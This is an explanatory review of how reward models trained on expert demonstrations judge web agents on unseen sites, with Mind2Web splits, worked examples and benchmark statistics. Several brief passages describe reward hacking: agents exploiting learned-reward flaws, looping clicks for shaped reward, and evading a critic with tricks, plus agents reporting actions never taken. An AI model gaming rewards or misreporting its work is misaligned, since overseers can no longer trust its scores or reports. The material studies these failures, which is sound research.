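# How well reward models trained on demonstrations judge agents on unseen websites and tasks

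## Reward models, demonstrations and held-out websites

A web agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks in a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, made up of the instruction, the pages or screenshots the agent saw, its actions and its final answer. A trajectory reward model reads this record and returns a score. Developers use the scores to choose among several attempts, to measure how often an agent succeeds, and to train agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward.

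Many reward models learn from demonstrations, which are trajectories from a human or machine expert that developers treat as a correct way to do the task. These models then score new agents on websites and tasks that the demonstrations didn't cover. Researchers call this difference between training data and later use a distribution shift, and the scores may be less accurate because of it.

One shopping task in *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), which had experts check a set of web agent trajectories, is to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. An expert could demonstrate it in six actions: open the Cereals category, sort by price, open the first box with a character on it, add it to the cart, go to checkout and place the order. The recorded agent found the right box (Cocoa Puffs, 10.4 oz), put it in the cart and told the user about it, but stopped without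 buying it. Another agent could search for "cereal", scroll through the results, back out of one wrong product and buy the same Cocoa Puffs after nine actions. The user would get the cereal, even though the agent's early actions look nothing like the expert's.

### What the model reads and returns

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write the scorer as a function $V(g, \tau)$ that takes a goal $g$ and a trajectory $\tau$ and, in the simplest case, returns 0 for failure or 1 for success. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole trajectory. A correct one would return 1 for the demonstration, 1 for the search-box purchase and 0 for the abandoned cart. A process reward model scores each step, so it can give credit for finding the Cocoa Puffs but not for stopping before checkout.

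There are two reasons to score individual steps. First, *ProgRM* (2025), a paper on phone agents, argues that an outcome score penalises every action in a failed attempt, even though some may be correct. Most of the actions behind the abandoned cart were right. Second, some actions cannot be undone. Best-of-N means sampling N attempts, or N candidate actions, and keeping the one with the highest score. *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent cannot make eight bookings of a non-refundable plane ticket and then choose the best, so it has to choose before each action. The drawback is that a process model must score an action before its effect is visible. The model in *WEB-SHEPHERD* gave a low score to a scroll that would have brought the needed information into view.

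The term "process reward" is not used consistently. Rosset and colleagues use it for a grade on a whole trajectory rather than a score for each step. They compute the grade from a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. Under their scheme, an agent that reaches the right product and then hits a login wall earns full process credit but fails on outcome, because the user does not get the product.

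Reward models would be unnecessary if a script could check every task. A script could check the cereal order on a copy of a shop that researchers run themselves, by looking for it in the shop's records. Open-ended requests are harder. Lù and colleagues describe a user who asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The script accepts only the bare name of the park, so an agent that names Acadia in a full sentence fails. Across their benchmarks, the official scripts recognised 55.9% of the attempts that experts had marked as successes. *Weblica* (2026), which builds training environments for web agents, uses GPT-4o as the judge for the same reason and reports 88% agreement with human evaluations. In that role GPT-4o is a prompted judge, meaning a general language model that is given instructions for judging a trajectory but is not trained to do it.

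### Where the training signal comes from

One way to train a reward model on demonstrations is to compare the expert's action at each step with alternatives. In the cereal demonstration, the expert first clicks the Cereals category. Developers show the same page to other models, sample their actions, and keep some that differ from the expert's as rejected examples. The reward model then learns to prefer the expert's click. Kim and colleagues trained Web-Shepherd this way, and *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains new reward models on the same data. However, typing "cereal" into the search box is also a good first action. Kim and colleagues use rules to remove valid alternatives from the rejected examples, but they acknowledge that the rules cannot guarantee this in every case. Any valid action that remains trains the model to score a good route too low.

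Position within a demonstration can also serve as a label. Step $t$ of a trajectory with $T$ steps gets the progress value $t/T$, so adding the cereal to the cart, step 4 of 6, gets 0.67. This needs no annotation, but it assumes that every step moves the task forward by the same amount. *ProgRM* calls steps that achieve nothing "hollow". It gathers the successful trajectories for a task, groups similar ones, extracts the longest sequence of actions that each group shares, and measures progress along that "recipe". An idle scroll then adds nothing, and a failed attempt can still earn partial credit. The search-box route would get its own recipe if someone had recorded a success by that route.

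Robotics uses the same shortcut and has the same problem. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) reports that time-based labels encourage scores that rise smoothly, while real progress is often uneven. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) adds that the assumption of steady progress holds on successful demonstrations. Some of the methods it surveys therefore repeat or reverse parts of a recording, so that the labels stall or fall and the model learns to recognize setbacks.

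The remaining signal is a success label, a yes-or-no judgment from a person or a script on whether the attempt accomplished the task. Any attempt by an agent can be labeled, so the training data can include real failures like the abandoned cart.

A reward model is demonstration-trained when its standard of good behaviour comes from an expert's recordings. This includes models trained to prefer the expert's actions to sampled alternatives, and models that treat a step's position in a demonstration as a measure of progress. It excludes models trained only on success labels. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the older distinction behind this definition, between imitation learning, which copies the expert's behaviour directly, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward whose maximisation would lead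 to that behaviour. *ProgRM* is a borderline case because its recipes come from successful runs of two language-model agents rather than from a human expert, and its training set mixes 5,729 successes with 4,709 failures. *OpenWebRL* (2026) is not demonstration-trained. It uses GPT-4.1 as a prompted judge, then trains a much smaller judge on 12,500 agent attempts labelled with GPT-4.1's verdicts. The smaller judge's standard therefore comes from GPT-4.1, and it is likely to repeat GPT-4.1's mistakes.

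### The Mind2Web splits

The usual test sets for unseen websites come from *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023). Crowd workers proposed tasks on 137 real websites in five top-level domains (Travel, Shopping, Service, Entertainment and Information) and recorded themselves doing them. The researchers checked every recording, discarded 61 tasks and divided the remaining 2,350 as follows.

| Set | What it contains | Tasks | Websites |
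|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Everything outside the test sets | 1,009 | 73 |
| Cross-task | A random 20% of the data left once the other two test sets are out, regardless of domain and website | 252 | 69 |
| Cross-website | Websites held out from each of the three remaining top-level domains | 177 | 10 per domain |
| Cross-domain | Two whole top-level domains, Information and Service | 912 | 73 |

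The task counts add up to 2,350, but the website counts don't add up to 137. The training and cross-domain splits share no sites, yet together they already exceed that total. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) gives counts for a cleaned version of the data, with 53 cross-domain websites and only 10 cross-website ones. Adding the 73 training websites makes 136, so these counts are probably right. A cross-website result may therefore depend on ten sites, few enough for one unusual site to change it.

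The cross-task set is the easiest test. The training data include other pages of the same websites and probably similar tasks. *AdaptAgent* (2024) found that the overlap with the training tasks was large enough to inflate results, and rebuilt the set from the tasks least similar to any other on the same website. Not every paper does this, and *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) still reports results on the three splits under their original names.

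Deng and colleagues tested agents, not reward models, on the splits. Their largest fine-tuned model chose the right element and operation on 52.0% of steps in the cross-task set, 38.9% in the cross-website set and 39.6% in the cross-domain set. Accuracy fell by about 13 points on new websites and did not fall further in new subject areas. They attributed the drop to the variety of site designs rather than subject matter.

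All three splits leave four other things as they were:

- Platform. Every task runs on a website, mostly an English-language one popular in the United States. Phone apps and desktop programs are absent. *OSReward* (2026) collected human-labelled trajectories on four platforms to test judges more widely.
- Task length. In the cleaned data the average is 7.7 actions for training, 7.6 for cross-task, 7.2 for cross-website and 5.9 for cross-domain, so the held-out tasks are if anything shorter. Rosset and colleagues mention workflows of hundreds of steps.
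- Observation format. A reward model may get raw HTML, screenshots or an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the elements on a page. A split by website does not vary this. One prompted judge that Lù and colleagues tried missed 14% of the successful trajectories when it read the tree and 22% when it read the screenshot.
- The agent that acted. The model that chooses an agent's actions is its policy, and a change in who produced the trajectories is a policy shift. Mind2Web contains only people, and the researchers trimmed needless steps out of 187 recordings. Agents loop, get stuck and report things they never did. WebRL, a training method that *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes, deals with this by training its reward model on trajectories from the agent it is currently improving.

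### How to count agreement

Tests of whole-trajectory verdicts start from four counts. *ProgRM* gives them, as percentages, for an outcome reward model that learned from success labels (so not a demonstration-trained one). On its 150 test tasks in a phone app they come to:

| | Attempt succeeded | Attempt failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model said success | 81 | 33 |
| Model said failure | 7 | 29 |

Precision is the share of attempts the model labelled successful that did succeed, 81 of 114, or 71%. Recall is the share of successful attempts that the model labelled successful, 81 of 88, or 92%. The false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it labelled failed, 7 of 88, or 8%. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it labelled successful, 33 of 62, or 53%. Precision reached 71% despite the high false positive rate because the base rate, the share of all attempts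 that succeeded, was 59%.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. *Hippo* (2026) gives the formula as $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The model and the environment agreed on 110 of 150 attempts, so $p_o$ is 0.73. The model labeled 76% of attempts successful and the environment labeled 59% successful. Two raters assigning labels at random at those rates would agree about 55% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.55 and kappa is 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can drop faster than plain agreement. In a human audit of the automatic judge in *Hippo*, agreement was 94.3% overall with a kappa of 0.89, but 84.6% on the map website with a kappa of 0.69. Kappa also changes with the base rate, even when the two error rates stay the same.

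In a step-level test, the reward model scores the expert's action at each step of a demonstration along with several rejected actions, four in the set-up of Kim and colleagues. Suppose the expert's action ranks 1st, 1st, 2nd, 1st, 1st and 4th over the six steps of the cereal demonstration. Mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the rank, which gives $(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.25)/6 = 0.79$. Random scoring of five actions would give 0.46. Step accuracy is the share of steps where the expert's action ranks first, here 4 of 6, compared with 20% for random scoring. Trajectory accuracy is the share of demonstrations in which the expert's action ranks first at every step, so this demonstration counts as a miss. Trajectory accuracy depends heavily on length. A model that is right on 90% of steps, with independent errors, gets a whole six-step trajectory right 53% of the time and a twenty-step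 one 12% of the time.

### Matching the demonstrator and judging success

The ranking measures treat the demonstrator's action as the correct one, while precision, recall and kappa use a success label. The cereal attempts show how these standards can disagree. The search-box purchase succeeds even though it departs from the expert's actions at the first click, whereas the abandoned cart could match every expert action up to checkout and still be a failure.

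Success labels have problems too, because someone has to decide what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, so they have to decide whether a table booked through OpenTable is acceptable when the user asked for Resy. They lean towards yes. Still, users care about whether the task was done, not whether the agent clicked where a crowd worker clicked in 2023.

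Zheng and colleagues tested agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks by comparing their predicted actions with the recorded ones and by running them on the live websites, where a person decided whether each task was complete. They updated expired dates and replaced tasks that website changes had made impossible. Their own agent, SeeAct, which prompts GPT-4V, matched the recording at every step on 3.3% of tasks and completed 37.8% live. FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, matched on 4.4% and completed 8.9%, so SeeAct ranked lower on agreement with the demonstrations but higher on live completion.

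Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to tasks having several workable plans, only one of which is in the recording. Live agents can also recover from a slip, whereas under the all-steps rule a single slip fails the task. Deng and colleagues had warned in the original paper that their offline test would fail some valid routes. None of these numbers comes from a reward model, but the Mind2Web part of Kim and colleagues' ranking test uses the same recordings as its answer key. A high score there on an unseen website shows that the model can pick the annotator's action out of five, but not whether it would pass the search-box purchase or fail the abandoned cart.

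## What theory says demonstrations can teach about new tasks

The expert who bought the cereal wanted to place an order, and opened the Cereals category because it was a convenient way to get there. A reward model that inferred the goal could judge a purchase in any shop, while one that learned only the clicks would work only in shops where the same clicks lead to the same places. Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to infer the goal behind observed behaviour.

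### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. A reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Requiring the expert's behaviour to score clearly higher than the alternatives rules out the zero reward but leaves many others.

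One family of candidates has an exact description. Let $s$ be the current page, $a$ the action and $s'$ the page that follows. A potential $\Phi$ is any function that gives each page a number. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the following change to a reward $r$ never alters which behaviour is best:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 1$, the added terms cancel along a route because each page's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Two attempts with the same start and end therefore gain the same amount. An expert on that site would behave the same way under $r$ and $r'$, so more demonstrations from the same site cannot distinguish the two rewards.

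A simplified online shop has three pages. On the home page, "Shop" opens the product page and "Deals" opens an advert, which has only a "Back" button. Reward A gives 1 for placing the order and subtracts 0.1 per click. Reward B adds shaping to Reward A, with a potential of 0.5 on the product page and 0 elsewhere.

| Page and click | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Home, "Shop" | −0.1 | 0.4 |
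| Home, "Deals" | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Advert, "Back" | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Product, "Buy" | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The direct purchase ("Shop", "Buy") earns 0.8 under both. Looking at the advert first earns 0.6 under both. A second shop swaps the "Shop" and "Deals" buttons, so that "Deals" opens the product. The direct purchase is then "Deals", "Buy", which earns 0.8 under A but 0.3 under B. Clicking "Shop", going back, and then buying earns 0.6 under both, so B ranks the detour above the direct route. Under B, an agent can also gain 0.3 a round by alternating between "Shop" and "Back" without ever buying anything.

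Reward B fails because its score for a click is based on the first shop's layout. If the model applied the potential to the page that opened, the additions would cancel in the second shop too. A process reward model that scores a click before it takes effect, as Web-Shepherd does, can't use that page. It has to predict where the click leads from what it learned on the training sites.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a learned reward still works after the effects of actions change. The main condition is that the learned reward depends only on the state. If the true reward also depends only on the state, actions have predictable results and the states are sufficiently connected, their method can recover the true reward up to a constant. They tested this by reusing a reward learned in one maze after moving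 the wall, and a reward learned for a simulated four-legged robot after disabling two of its legs. State-only rewards carried over much better than rewards that also depended on actions.

On a website, the state is the page plus whatever the site has stored, such as a cart. "An order for Cocoa Puffs exists" is a state-only reward, and it stays correct when the buttons are swapped. But the theorem assumes that the states stay the same. The second maze has the same positions as the first, whereas a new website has pages the model has never seen. The cross-website split changes both the pages and what the clicks do, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it.

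Judging by outcomes also helps in practice. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked four prompted language models to pick the action a human had taken from ten candidates on a test website. When they saw only the current page, the models were right 49% of the time on average. GPT-4o improved from 53% to 73% when it also saw the page that each action would open. None of these models were trained on demonstrations, so the result doesn't show whether a learned reward transfers.

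### Separating the expert from other agents

Recent methods choose among the possible rewards by contrasting the expert with another agent. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, start from a model in which the expert produces a trajectory $\tau$ with probability proportional to $\exp(r(\tau))$. Making the demonstrations as likely as possible then gives this gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla r(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{optimal under } r}[\nabla r(\tau)]$$

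The first term raises the reward of what the expert did. The second lowers the reward of what an agent would do if it were optimal under the current reward. No one can list everything such an agent might write or click, so Wu and colleagues sample from an agent that they train at the same time, and reweight the samples to correct for the difference between it and the optimal agent. Behaviour that neither the expert nor the trained agent produced does not enter the calculation, so its score depends on how the neural network generalises. Sun and van der Schaar note a related limit, that a model learning only from recordings, such as Mind2Web's, cannot explore behaviour missing from the data.

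Wu and colleagues prove that their objective is equivalent to training a classifier to tell the expert from the agent. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train such a classifier and use its log-odds as the reward. If the classifier is perfect and sees equal numbers of expert and agent actions, the reward for an action is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the expert takes it to how often the agent does.

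Suppose the expert opens the Cereals category 60% of the time and uses the search box 10% of the time, while the agent opens the category 20% of the time and searches 50% of the time. The category click scores $\ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10$ and the search scores $\ln(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$, although both lead to the cereal. If the agent had searched only 5% of the time, the same search would have scored $+0.69$. The score measures how much more or less often the expert takes an action than one particular agent does, so its meaning depends on the agent.

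Fanconi and colleagues warn that labelling all expert examples good and all agent examples bad teaches the model to recognise style. Their method, R-AIRL, is for written solutions to reasoning problems, and it includes both styles among the good and the bad examples. The good examples are the expert's solutions and the agent's solutions that reach the expert's answer. The bad examples are the agent's solutions that reach a different answer and copies of the expert's solutions with deliberate errors, such as a flipped sign or an altered number.

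They tested the change on school maths problems with a small model (Qwen2.5-3B). With the plain split, a correct solution outscored an incorrect one 62% of the time, where 50% is chance. Sorting by answer raised this to 77%, and adding the damaged solutions raised it to 85%. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47 with sorting, then to 0.54 with the damaged solutions. The full set of damaged solutions also cut the correlation between reward and formatting from 0.28 to 0.11.

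Style misleads a scorer most when it correlates with success in the training data but not afterwards. Mind2Web recordings are tidy, and some have been trimmed. A scorer that had learned to reward tidiness would score an agent too low if it searched, scrolled, backed out of a wrong page and then bought the right box, and too high if it clicked neatly through the category pages but stopped at the cart without buying. This is less of a problem when the scorer only has to choose among several attempts by one agent, because those attempts share most of their style.

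A test on unseen websites may not reveal that a scorer has learned the crowd workers' habits. The workers recorded the held-out sites in the same way as the training sites, so such a scorer can still rank the workers' actions first.

### Progress labels on short and unusual routes

Progress labels don't require the comparison with another agent. Chae and colleagues trained a value function, a model that estimates how promising a situation is, to predict the labels $t/T$ on Mind2Web demonstrations. Their agent proposes a few actions, a second model (the "world model") describes the page that each would open, and the value function scores these descriptions. The agent then takes the action with the highest score.

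Suppose an expert needed ten steps to buy a product, filtering a long list, opening the product page at step 6, reaching checkout at step 9 and ordering at step 10. An agent does it in four, by searching for the product by name, opening it, clicking "Buy now" and confirming. There are several ways to score those four steps:

| Agent's step | Position in its own attempt | Scorer that counts steps against the expert's ten | Scorer that recognises the expert's pages |
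|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search results | 0.25 | 0.1 | no matching page |
| 2. Product page | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3. Checkout | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4. Order placed | 1.00 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A scorer that counted steps would give the completed purchase 0.4, the same as the expert's fourth step, when the expert was still filtering the list. The value function of Chae and colleagues receives the instruction, the page, the action and the predicted next page, but no step number. It has to infer progress from the page, so its scores should be closer to the last column and it should score the ending correctly. It is weakest at the first step, where it has nothing to base a score on because the expert never saw the search results. A low score there would send the agent to the category menu instead.

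The ranking of two attempts also depends on how a developer combines the step scores. If each step's label is the fraction of its own attempt completed, the expert's ten labels add up to 5.5 and the agent's four to 2.5, so summing favours the slower attempt. Averaging favours the faster one, at 0.625 against 0.55, and using only the final score gives a tie.

An agent on the product page, which the expert reached at step 6, might take a valid detour back to the list to compare the price per ounce of another box. The list was the expert's step 5, so "Back" scores about 0.5, while "Add to cart", the expert's step 7, scores about 0.7. The value function therefore ranks adding to the cart higher, even if the user asked for the cheapest option and comparing prices made sense.

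Detours within the demonstrations cause a different problem. If the expert had gone back once and finished in 12 steps, the list's label would be 5/12 (0.42) on the first visit and 7/12 (0.58) on the second. A model given only the current page and action cannot distinguish the visits, so it learns a value in between.

The labels still helped somewhat on new sites. Chae and colleagues tried the value function on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites that are not in Mind2Web. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 9.4% of tasks without a scorer, 13.5% with the trained value function, and 12.7% with a prompted GPT-4o-mini as the scorer. The difference between the two scorers is about seven tasks. The world model had also trained on WebArena pages, so the sites were not new to the whole system.

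On 200 of the tasks, removing the predicted next page lowered success from 22.0% to 18.0%, a difference of only eight tasks. This is consistent with the button example, where the problem was scoring the click instead of the page it opened.

The Mind2Web splits suggest roughly how the benefit shrinks as test tasks differ more from the training data. Adding the world model and value function to a GPT-3.5-Turbo agent raised the share of tasks on which it matched the recording at every step from 15.3% to 25.4% for new tasks on training websites, from 6.2% to 8.5% on new websites, and from 9.5% to 10.1% in new domains. The world model also learned from the Mind2Web training sites, so the smaller gains could come from either component.

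### Ranking attempts to go beyond the best one

A model that learns only to resemble an expert has no reason to score a better attempt higher than the expert's. Brown and colleagues (2019) proposed T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, to get around this. It starts from several demonstrations of mixed quality and a ranking of them. The loss, as Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, give it, is:

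$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \frac{\exp R(\tau_j)}{\exp R(\tau_i) + \exp R(\tau_j)}$$

$R(\tau)$ is the sum of the predicted step rewards, and $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ means that $\tau_j$ ranks higher. If the better attempt gets a total of 2 and the worse one 1, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the totals are swapped, it adds 1.31. Training therefore pushes the totals into the ranked order but does not determine how large any total should be.

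Suppose three successful purchases took 12, 10 and 8 steps, and someone ranks the shorter ones higher. A reward of −1 per step fits this ranking, with totals of −12, −10 and −8. It gives a four-step purchase −4, which is higher than any demonstration, but it also gives −4 to an attempt that abandons the cart after four steps, and 0 to an agent that does nothing. The ranking contained no information about failure because every ranked attempt had succeeded. Adding some failures at the bottom of the ranking would fix this case.

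T-REX assumes that whatever separates better demonstrations from worse ones also separates better attempts from worse ones outside the range of the demonstrations. The assumption fails when a side effect, such as length, explains the ranking as well as the goal does. It also fails when more of something helps only up to a point. For example, applying search filters narrows a list usefully until one of them hides the right product. In tests by Brown and colleagues, random mistakes in the ranking did less damage, but a ranker who consistently favours the wrong thing would teach the model to do the same.

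Brown and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and simulated robot control. Agents trained on the learned reward often did more than twice as well as the best demonstration. Games and simulators have their own scores, so the researchers could check that the agents had really improved and weren't just exploiting flaws in the learned reward. However, they learned and used each reward in the same game. The result is evidence that a reward can extrapolate to better play in a familiar setting, which matters for agents that overtake their demonstrators, but not that it carries over to a different game or website.

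Yang and colleagues apply T-REX to agents that diagnose faults in companies' IT systems, where successful recordings are scarce. A prompted judge's scores can supply the ranking of trajectories that T-REX needs, but then the standard of good behaviour comes partly from the judge rather than an expert. Yang and colleagues reduce each trajectory to a short list of hand-designed states and actions, then learn a reward over those states. They use this reward to train a policy without further interaction, and steer the agent through its prompt using the policy's recommendations.

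The reduction is relevant to the gap in Fu and colleagues' theorem because, if two shops both reduce to "results list", "product page" and "cart", a reward over those states can apply to both. However, anything the reduction leaves out, such as which box is in the cart, cannot affect the score. Yang and colleagues report consistent improvements over the original agents, but they tested only one kind of task, so the claim that the method extends to other enterprise agents is still a conjecture.

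### Transfer tests on language models

The most direct test of transfer comes from R-AIRL. Fanconi and colleagues trained each reward model on one of three collections of questions (school maths; general science and other academic subjects; medical exams), then used it to pick the best of 16 answers to each question in all three. With two base models, this gave 18 pairings, 12 of which had different training and test collections. In all 18, the reward model's picks were more accurate than random picks, by 1.9 to 13.0 points.

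The transfer was uneven. With a Llama base model, the medical reward added 12.1 points on school maths, as much as the reward trained on maths. The maths reward added 3.0 points on medical questions, while the medical reward added 11.5.

These good results come from an easier kind of change than a new website. One model wrote all the candidate answers, so differences in style were small. The rules of the environment also stayed the same. Sun and van der Schaar point out that in text generation the next state is always the old text plus the new word, whatever the subject. The effect of a click is not fixed in this way, and the failure in the button example could not occur in these tests.

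Fanconi and colleagues used R-AIRL to train a Qwen2.5-7B model on school maths. The model reached 85.8% accuracy when rewarded only at the end of the solution, but 38.4% when rewarded on every token (a word or piece of a word). Direct imitation of the expert reached 70.1%. The researchers attribute the poor result with per-token rewards to the classifier's many small mistakes, which the agent then learns from.

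rePIRL uses success labels as well as demonstrations. Wu and colleagues collected expert solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, checked the agent's own solutions automatically and treated the correct ones as further expert examples. Only the agent's wrong solutions count against it. In the main experiment the learned reward supplements the automatic check. For the 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five maths tests was 33.5%, against 31.7% with the check alone.

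About three quarters of that gain comes from one contest of 30 problems, where the scores of 10.0% and 3.3% correspond to three correct answers and one. The lead shrank to 0.7 points when Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem instead of taking the single most likely one.

In a more informative transfer test, they froze the reward model and used it to train a new 4-billion-parameter model on a different set of maths problems, without checking any answers. The new model did about as well as one trained on checked answers. A separate penalty for badly formatted answers helped stop it from gaming the reward. Because the new problems were still maths, this corresponds to a cross-task test rather than a cross-domain one.

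In *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), a critic compares an expert's answer with the agent's answer to the same question, then labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The agent earns reward when the critic labels its answer as the expert's, and a smaller reward for a tie. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 54.4%, compared with 40.7% for direct imitation and 57.7% for training with an automatic checker. The test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so these figures do not measure transfer between subjects.

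Unlike in training, the critic had no expert answer to compare against at test time, when Cai and colleagues ran knockout tournaments between the agent's own answers. Picking from 16 answers this way raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a general maths collection from 57.8% to 68.4%. A critic judging a web agent on a new site would also lack an expert example, since no one would have recorded a demonstration there.

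The critic also had to keep training on the agent's old behaviour, so half of its training prompts came from a store of the agent's past answers. Without the store, the agent cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, and the critic eventually rated every comparison a tie. The smallest model's accuracy on the maths collection fell from 41.3% to 35.4%.

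## Ranking the expert's action on unseen websites

The maths experiments kept the rules of the environment fixed, but a new website changes them. To test this, Kim and colleagues trained Web-Shepherd on demonstrations from one group of websites, then measured how often it ranked an expert's action above the alternatives on other sites.

### How Web-Shepherd learns and scores

The training data, called the WebPRM Collection, comes from sites in Mind2Web's training set. Kim and colleagues dropped the sites that block automated browsers, which left 50. Annotators took a three-hour course, wrote 20 tasks for each site and recorded themselves doing them. Reviewers discarded 15% of the tasks. The remaining 851 contain 9,473 expert actions, about 11 per task.

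The rejected actions, up to five per step, came from GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the expert recordings. There are 30,960 in total, a little over three for each expert action.

GPT-4o then read each instruction with its recording and wrote a checklist, usually of three to five subgoals. The subgoals are coarse (applying two filters counts as one, for example) because a list of exact clicks would suit only the site it came from. GPT-4o also wrote checklists for about 1,000 Mind2Web training instructions and for new instructions modelled on existing ones, which brought the total to about 3,600.

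Web-Shepherd learns to write a checklist from the instruction, and to judge a proposed action against a checklist. For each action it writes a short assessment and labels every item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The score uses the probabilities that the model gives to these labels:

$$r(o,a) = \frac{1}{KL}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[P_{k,l}(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_{k,l}(\text{In Progress})\Big]$$

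Here $o$ is the current page, $a$ is the proposed action, $L$ is the number of checklist items, and $K = 5$ is the number of assessments the model writes.

Suppose the checklist for the cereal task is "find the cheapest box with a character", "add it to the cart" and "place the order". For a click on the Cereals category, the model might give the first item a 10% chance of "Yes" and an 80% chance of "In Progress", and rate the other two "No". The score is $(0.1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.17$. A click on an advert scores 0.03 if the first item gets a 20% chance of "In Progress" and is otherwise "No", as are the other two items, so the agent opens the category.

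When Kim and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter model's single most likely answer instead of its probabilities, its average trajectory accuracy fell from 63.7% to 14.8%. With only three labels and a handful of items, many candidate actions probably tied.

### Results on held-out sites

The test set, WebRewardBench, has 776 steps from 220 tasks. Each step has one expert action and four rejected ones. Mind2Web's three test splits supply 707 of the steps, and WebArena supplies the other 69. WebArena has no expert recordings, so the researchers made their own.

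Each cell below gives step accuracy, then trajectory accuracy, in percent. Every judge read the page as text and received a ready-made checklist. The task and step counts are inferred from the published percentages and add up to the stated totals.

| Test set | Tasks (steps) | Web-Shepherd 3B | Web-Shepherd 8B | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 40 (142) | 80.3 / 55.0 | 82.4 / 57.5 | 46.5 / 7.5 |
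| New websites | 39 (148) | 79.7 / 43.6 | 80.4 / 51.3 | 52.0 / 5.1 |
| New domains | 121 (417) | 79.1 / 47.1 | 85.9 / 61.2 | 51.3 / 11.6 |
| WebArena | 20 (69) | 85.5 / 60.0 | 95.7 / 85.0 | 53.6 / 15.0 |

The 8B model appears to do slightly worse on new websites than on new tasks, and best on WebArena, which is the furthest from its training data. Most of these gaps are too small to distinguish from chance with this number of tasks. The standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is 7.8 percentage points for new tasks, 8.0 for new websites, 4.4 for new domains and 8.0 for WebArena.

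The gap between new tasks and new websites is 6.2 points, with a standard error of 11.2. With samples this small, only a gap of about 22 points or more could be distinguished from zero, so the data are consistent with either a large drop on new websites or no drop. Results are 9.9 points higher on new domains than on new websites, a difference of about one standard error.

Step accuracy is more informative because there are more steps than tasks. It drops 2.0 points from new tasks to new websites, with a standard error of 4.6, so a true drop of much more than 11 points is unlikely. Steps within one task are not independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The agents that Deng and colleagues tested lost about 13 points from the same change. Ranking five given actions may generalize better to new websites than proposing an action.

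Two differences do exceed sampling noise. Web-Shepherd beats prompted GPT-4o on every set, by 46 points of trajectory accuracy even on new websites. The 8B model also scores 24 to 34 points higher on WebArena than on the other three sets, a gap of roughly 2.5 to 3 standard errors. However, the WebArena result comes from 20 tasks, and the 3B model shows no comparable gap.

Trajectory accuracy also looks better here than it would on full-length tasks, because WebRewardBench tasks average only 3.5 steps. If errors were independent, a judge that was right on 82.4% of steps would get every step right in a typical 7.7-step Mind2Web recording only about 23% of the time.

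### When the model writes its own checklist

Because an agent on an unfamiliar site has no ready-made checklist, Kim and colleagues repeated the test with checklists that Web-Shepherd generated. The 8B model's trajectory accuracy (with standard errors) changed as follows.

| Test set | Supplied checklist | Own checklist | Net tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 57.5 ± 7.8 | 50.0 ± 7.9 | 3 of 40 |
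| New websites | 51.3 ± 8.0 | 38.5 ± 7.8 | 5 of 39 |
| New domains | 61.2 ± 4.4 | 43.8 ± 4.5 | 21 of 121 |
| WebArena | 85.0 ± 8.0 | 80.0 ± 8.9 | 1 of 20 |

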